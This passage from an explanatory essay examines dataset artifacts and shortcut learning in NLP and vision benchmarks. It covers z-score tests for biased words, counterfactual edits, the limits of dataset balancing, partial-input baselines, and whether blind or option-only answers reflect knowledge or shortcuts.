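| 只, "only" (contradiction) | 207 of 280 | 74% | 0.77 | 14.4 |

PMI ranks "at least" first because it is the most reliable clue. It has the lowest z because it occurs less often, so there is less evidence. A z of 15 leaves no real doubt that a bias exists, but a builder still needs the share to know how well the word predicts the label.

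Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words from SNLI at once, so they set the threshold at a z-score of about 5, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 1%. A word used 216 times reaches this threshold if 49% of its uses occur with one label, while a word used 10,000 times reaches it at only 36%. The test therefore also flags very common words that lean slightly towards a label and that a PMI list would miss, such as "for" and "to" in neutral items.

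They tested whether models learn such biases by giving one-word inputs to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. A label's probability was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. This is weak evidence about the slight biases, because one-word inputs are unnatural and the top 50 probably include extreme cases like "nobody".

Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't reduce a bias. Suppose a dataset has two labels, and whenever a writer uses a certain word in a sentence with one of them, the writer discards the sentence with probability *r* and starts again. The share of the word's uses with the other label is then 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 10%, that share is 52.6%, whatever the dataset's size. But the z-statistic for its difference from 50% grows with the square root of the number of uses, *n*, and passes 5 after about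 9,000 uses, so larger datasets have more detectable artifacts even if their writers are no more biased.

Counts of flagged words are hard to compare across benchmarks. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about other people's mental states, reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar benchmarks. It counts a word as biased if its z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which would happen by chance for about 5% of frequent words. The percentages also depend on each benchmark's size and how many rare words it has.

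### When edits cancel a bias

Gardner and colleagues also worked out what minimal edits do to a biased word. Suppose that "amazing" occurs in 300 reviews, 200 positive and 100 negative, and that workers edit each review once without removing the word. The result depends on how often the edit changes the label:

| Label changes | Positive share, edited reviews | Positive share, originals and edits together |
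|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 67% |
| Half the time | 50% | 58% |
| Always | 33% | 50% |

Their proposition covers the middle column. Under certain assumptions, a word is unbiased in the edited set only if at least one of three conditions holds: it was unbiased to begin with, every edited text containing it gained it during editing, or the label changed in half of the edited texts containing it. The second condition is impractical, so they advise builders to change the label about half the time. The last column shows that this advice suits builders who use the edited texts alone. Those who combine them with the originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did with their film reviews, should change every label.

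The distinction affects how to read Gardner and colleagues' two examples, which come from the 2020 contrast sets. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the label changed in 43% of the edited texts containing the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions was still detectably biased. For the IMDb film reviews, the label always changed, and the edited reviews looked as biased as the originals. They present the IMDb result as a less successful case, but by the arithmetic above, the biases in the edited reviews should point the opposite way and largely cancel those in the originals.

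The proposition also assumes that whether a word changes is independent of whether the label changes, and that words occur independently of each other. Gardner and colleagues concede that human edits can't meet these assumptions. Suppose that workers change the label of half the reviews in the example, but delete "amazing" whenever they make a positive review negative. Of the edited reviews that still contain the word, 150 are positive and 50 negative, so the share that are positive rises from 67% to 75%. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking the bias of each word as the edits come in.

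### Too little balance and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that context can change the meaning of any word, and point out that the same is true of any combination of words. These four reviews expand their example into sentences:

| Review | Opinion |
|---|---|
| The film was very good. | positive |
| The film was very bad. | negative |
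| The film was not good. | negative |
| The film was not bad. | positive |

Each of the words "very", "not", "good" and "bad" occurs once with each label, so every z is zero. A model could get all four right by learning what "not" does. It could also memorize that "very good" and "not bad" are positive and that "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A model that memorized the pairs would get "The film was not very good" wrong and would have to guess on "The film was good".

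Pairs matter in real data too, since patterns of several words improved the hypothesis-only classifier in the *HypoNLI* experiments on SNLI.

To balance the pairs, a builder would have to add a negative review with "very good", perhaps a sarcastic one, and do the same for the other three. But if the dataset then consists of the same four sentences, each with both labels, there is nothing left to learn, because the uncertainty about the label given the whole text has risen from 0 bits to 1. Schwartz and Stanovsky make the general point that if the longest text has *n* words, balancing every combination of up to *n* words removes all the information about the label. They leave open whether any intermediate level of balance would remove all the shortcuts and keep enough to learn from.

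They see filtering with ever stronger models as a slow route to the same end, because each new model finds subtler patterns for the filter to delete. But no builder sets out to delete everything, and tasks with two parts offer a natural place to stop. When a task pairs a question with an image, a builder can balance every combination of words in the question and every feature of the image, while the two together still determine the answer. Groups of two images and two questions do this. This is much harder for film reviews, where a single text has to contain both the clues and the answer.

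### Correlations worth learning

Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are knowledge. When they wrote, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. It would have been Donald Trump if the conversation was about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. People rarely state such context, so a reader needs a default answer. Common sense also consists of defaults, such as expecting people to be happy when they receive a gift. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would teach a model not to expect either.

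They would rather add texts in which context overrides the default, such as negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models decline to answer when the context is missing. In their example, a reviewer writes that "to my great surprise" the film was different from what they expected, which could be praise or criticism. RoBERTa classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

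Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used the sentence "the pizza was amazing" as an example in his reply to Gardner and colleagues. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review, and the strict standard treats them alike. But changing "pizza" to "movie" does not change the opinion, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but few will use "amazing" as a criticism.

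Eisenstein also shows that natural text would rarely meet the standard. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that 10% of each use a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". "Wasn't" then doesn't predict whether a review is positive, but 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective are positive. To balance the adjectives as well, reviewers would have to negate half of their statements. Builders cannot use a measure of correlation to decide which words to balance, so Eisenstein concludes that the choice requires knowledge of the task.

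Gardner and colleagues make a similar exception themselves. In the UD English data, they found that "have" followed by "of" nearly always has the same structure. They don't call this an artifact, because English grammar hardly allows anything else.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes the difference with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity for a label is the chance that an item would lose that label if something else replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that an item with another label would gain that label if the feature were added. The name "Spielberg" in a film review has a low probability of both, so a model should ignore it. "Not" in a contradiction is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a model must use it together with the rest of the sentence, even after balancing has made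 both words uninformative on their own.

This also makes tests harder to interpret. To check whether a model relies on "Spielberg", a builder can swap the name and see if the prediction changes. For word overlap, the builder has to keep the overlap and change something else, which may add a new difficulty. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on items with high overlap and no entailment. It got 56.2% right on HANS but 93.6% on such items from MNLI. HANS uses sentence structures that are rare in MNLI, so some of the failures researchers attributed to the overlap shortcut may come from unfamiliar grammar. But the MNLI items are also easier because they include hypotheses with just over 80% overlap, and the shortcut mostly affects models when the overlap is complete.

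*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that balancing training data may fail to make a model robust, depending on the causal relationships in the data. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), small models had to learn whether the sum of a list of numbers is odd or even, but could use the shortcut of checking whether the largest number is odd or even. None of the two-layer models reliably learned the real rule when the shortcut was right for half the training examples, but 77% did when it was right for 90% of them. Single-layer models showed the opposite trend, so the result isn't a general argument for leaving shortcuts in datasets.

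Much of this dispute concerns what a model learns from a dataset. Brown and colleagues note that most benchmarks for models that process images and text now come with only a test set. Balancing a test set does not remove knowledge a model learned elsewhere. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves suggest that dataset builders stop building large training sets and focus on large test sets.

### A shortcut that every partial-input model misses

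Even if a builder balances each part of the input completely, an easy shortcut can remain. Take the running dog and the sleeping dog from the example of linked groups, and suppose that the first is on grass and the second on a carpet:

| Question | Background | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog running? | grass | yes |
| Is the dog running? | carpet | no |
| Is the dog asleep? | grass | no |
| Is the dog asleep? | carpet | yes |

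As before, a model can't get the whole group right from the questions alone or the photographs alone. But a model given the question and a single green or brown pixel from the background can answer all four without finding the dog, so requiring the whole group to be right doesn't protect against this shortcut.

A builder could add photographs of a dog asleep on grass and a dog running on a carpet, so that the pixel no longer predicts whether the dog is asleep or running. Editing the dog's pose in the same photograph would also work, since the background stays the same. Either method removes only the clue the builder has thought of.

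Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made the same point by adding code words to SNLI. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the combination indicated the label. With A in the premise, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. A model that sees both sentences can therefore get every label from the code words, which are useless to a model that sees only one.

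They then looked for such shortcuts in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1%, and 74.6% when they added just the last noun of the premise. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers would have called "hard". In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly predicted a contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

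A low partial-input score therefore rules out only the clues that the tested model could find in that part of the input. Feng and colleagues see no way to list all the other clues in advance. Dataset builders can still easily extend the test by adding one small piece of the missing part at a time, such as a noun, a background color or a list of the objects in the picture.

A high partial-input score also doesn't prove that models trained on the full input depend on the clue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took items that a partial-input model labels correctly and edited the rest of the input so that the label changed. Models trained on the full input did use the edited context, even when it conflicted with a strong clue. Results on the premises edited by Kaushik and colleagues look more mixed. BERT trained on all of SNLI scored 54.3%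 on them, far above a hypothesis-only model but far below the 88% that Feng and colleagues' BERT scored on ordinary items. The model evidently used the premise, but clues in the hypothesis probably still misled it at times.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a more direct check on models that look for the error in an AI agent's record of its work. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's answer must come from moving the cue.

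### Knowledge or shortcut?

The crying boy is a borderline case. Feng and colleagues call the camera clue an artifact because people wouldn't judge the hypothesis from that word. But people do usually smile for photographs, so the model may have picked up a fact about the world. What the builder wants the score to show determines whether this matters. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses a term from psychology for the underlying requirement, construct validity, which means that a test measures the thing its builder intends to measure. Take a model that answers "yellow" to a question about the color of a banana without seeing the picture:

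| What the score should show | Is the blind answer a valid success? |
|---|---|
| The model can recognize colors in photographs | No |
| The model notices when an object looks unusual | No, and the test also needs green bananas |
| Users get right answers about everyday photographs | Yes, if the test photographs resemble theirs |
| The model knows about fruit | Yes, and the picture is unnecessary |

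Researchers have no shared rule for such cases. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how papers justify calling a correlation spurious and found that very few rely on a causal definition. Researchers instead consider whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds for new data, whether a person would use it and whether it does harm. These criteria can conflict. The correlation between bananas and yellow is irrelevant to a test of color vision, but it holds for most new bananas, and people would use it to guess too.

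For vision benchmarks, Brown and colleagues take the strict view that any pattern that makes the image unnecessary is a shortcut, wherever it comes from. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video from knowing how tall refrigerators usually are. Yuan and colleagues also treat world knowledge and revealing wording as equally damaging to a visual test. This view is reasonable as long as people read the score as a measure of vision. On MMMU's university exam questions, Brown and colleagues found that a larger language model raised LLaVA-OneVision's score more than access to the images did. A higher MMMU score is therefore poor evidence of better vision, though it may still be good evidence of academic knowledge.

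*MIRAGE* reports that leading models given no images kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks, and that medical benchmarks were especially easy to answer this way.

Some researchers are more lenient about text benchmarks. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. They also sorted 180 of the models' reasoning traces by strategy. In some, the model used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where its answer was right and 9% where its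 answer was wrong.

*BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which a model can reach the same answer by two routes. The options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model can choose the can because it is the only drink, which bypasses the question. It can also infer from the options that the question is about recycling and choose the can on that basis, which requires some of the knowledge the question tests.

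Accuracy alone can't distinguish these routes, and reasoning traces are uncertain evidence of how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues found that their traces passed several checks, but they couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. They also tried changing the options, which is more practical. One question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, a model picked the car engine because the other options were kitchen items. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model could no longer find the answer this way. A dataset builder can make this repair without deciding whether the original success was legitimate.

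Some correct answers given without the image come from luck rather than from knowledge or a shortcut. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. Without the image, GPT-6 Astra answered that the conductor was too far away, which happened to be right. It also correctly guessed which side of a player a puck had passed, though it got this question wrong on all three attempts with the image.

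A builder who cares about both everyday usefulness and vision can keep the natural distribution and report two scores. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020) separated questions with frequent answers from those with rare ones. The better of two blind models scored 34.8% on frequent answers and 24.0% on rare ones, while the best model with access to the images scored 57.7% and 49.8%. The latter model's score on frequent answers includes whatever it gained from knowing which answers are usual, and its score on rare answers shows how well it did when that knowledge helped less.
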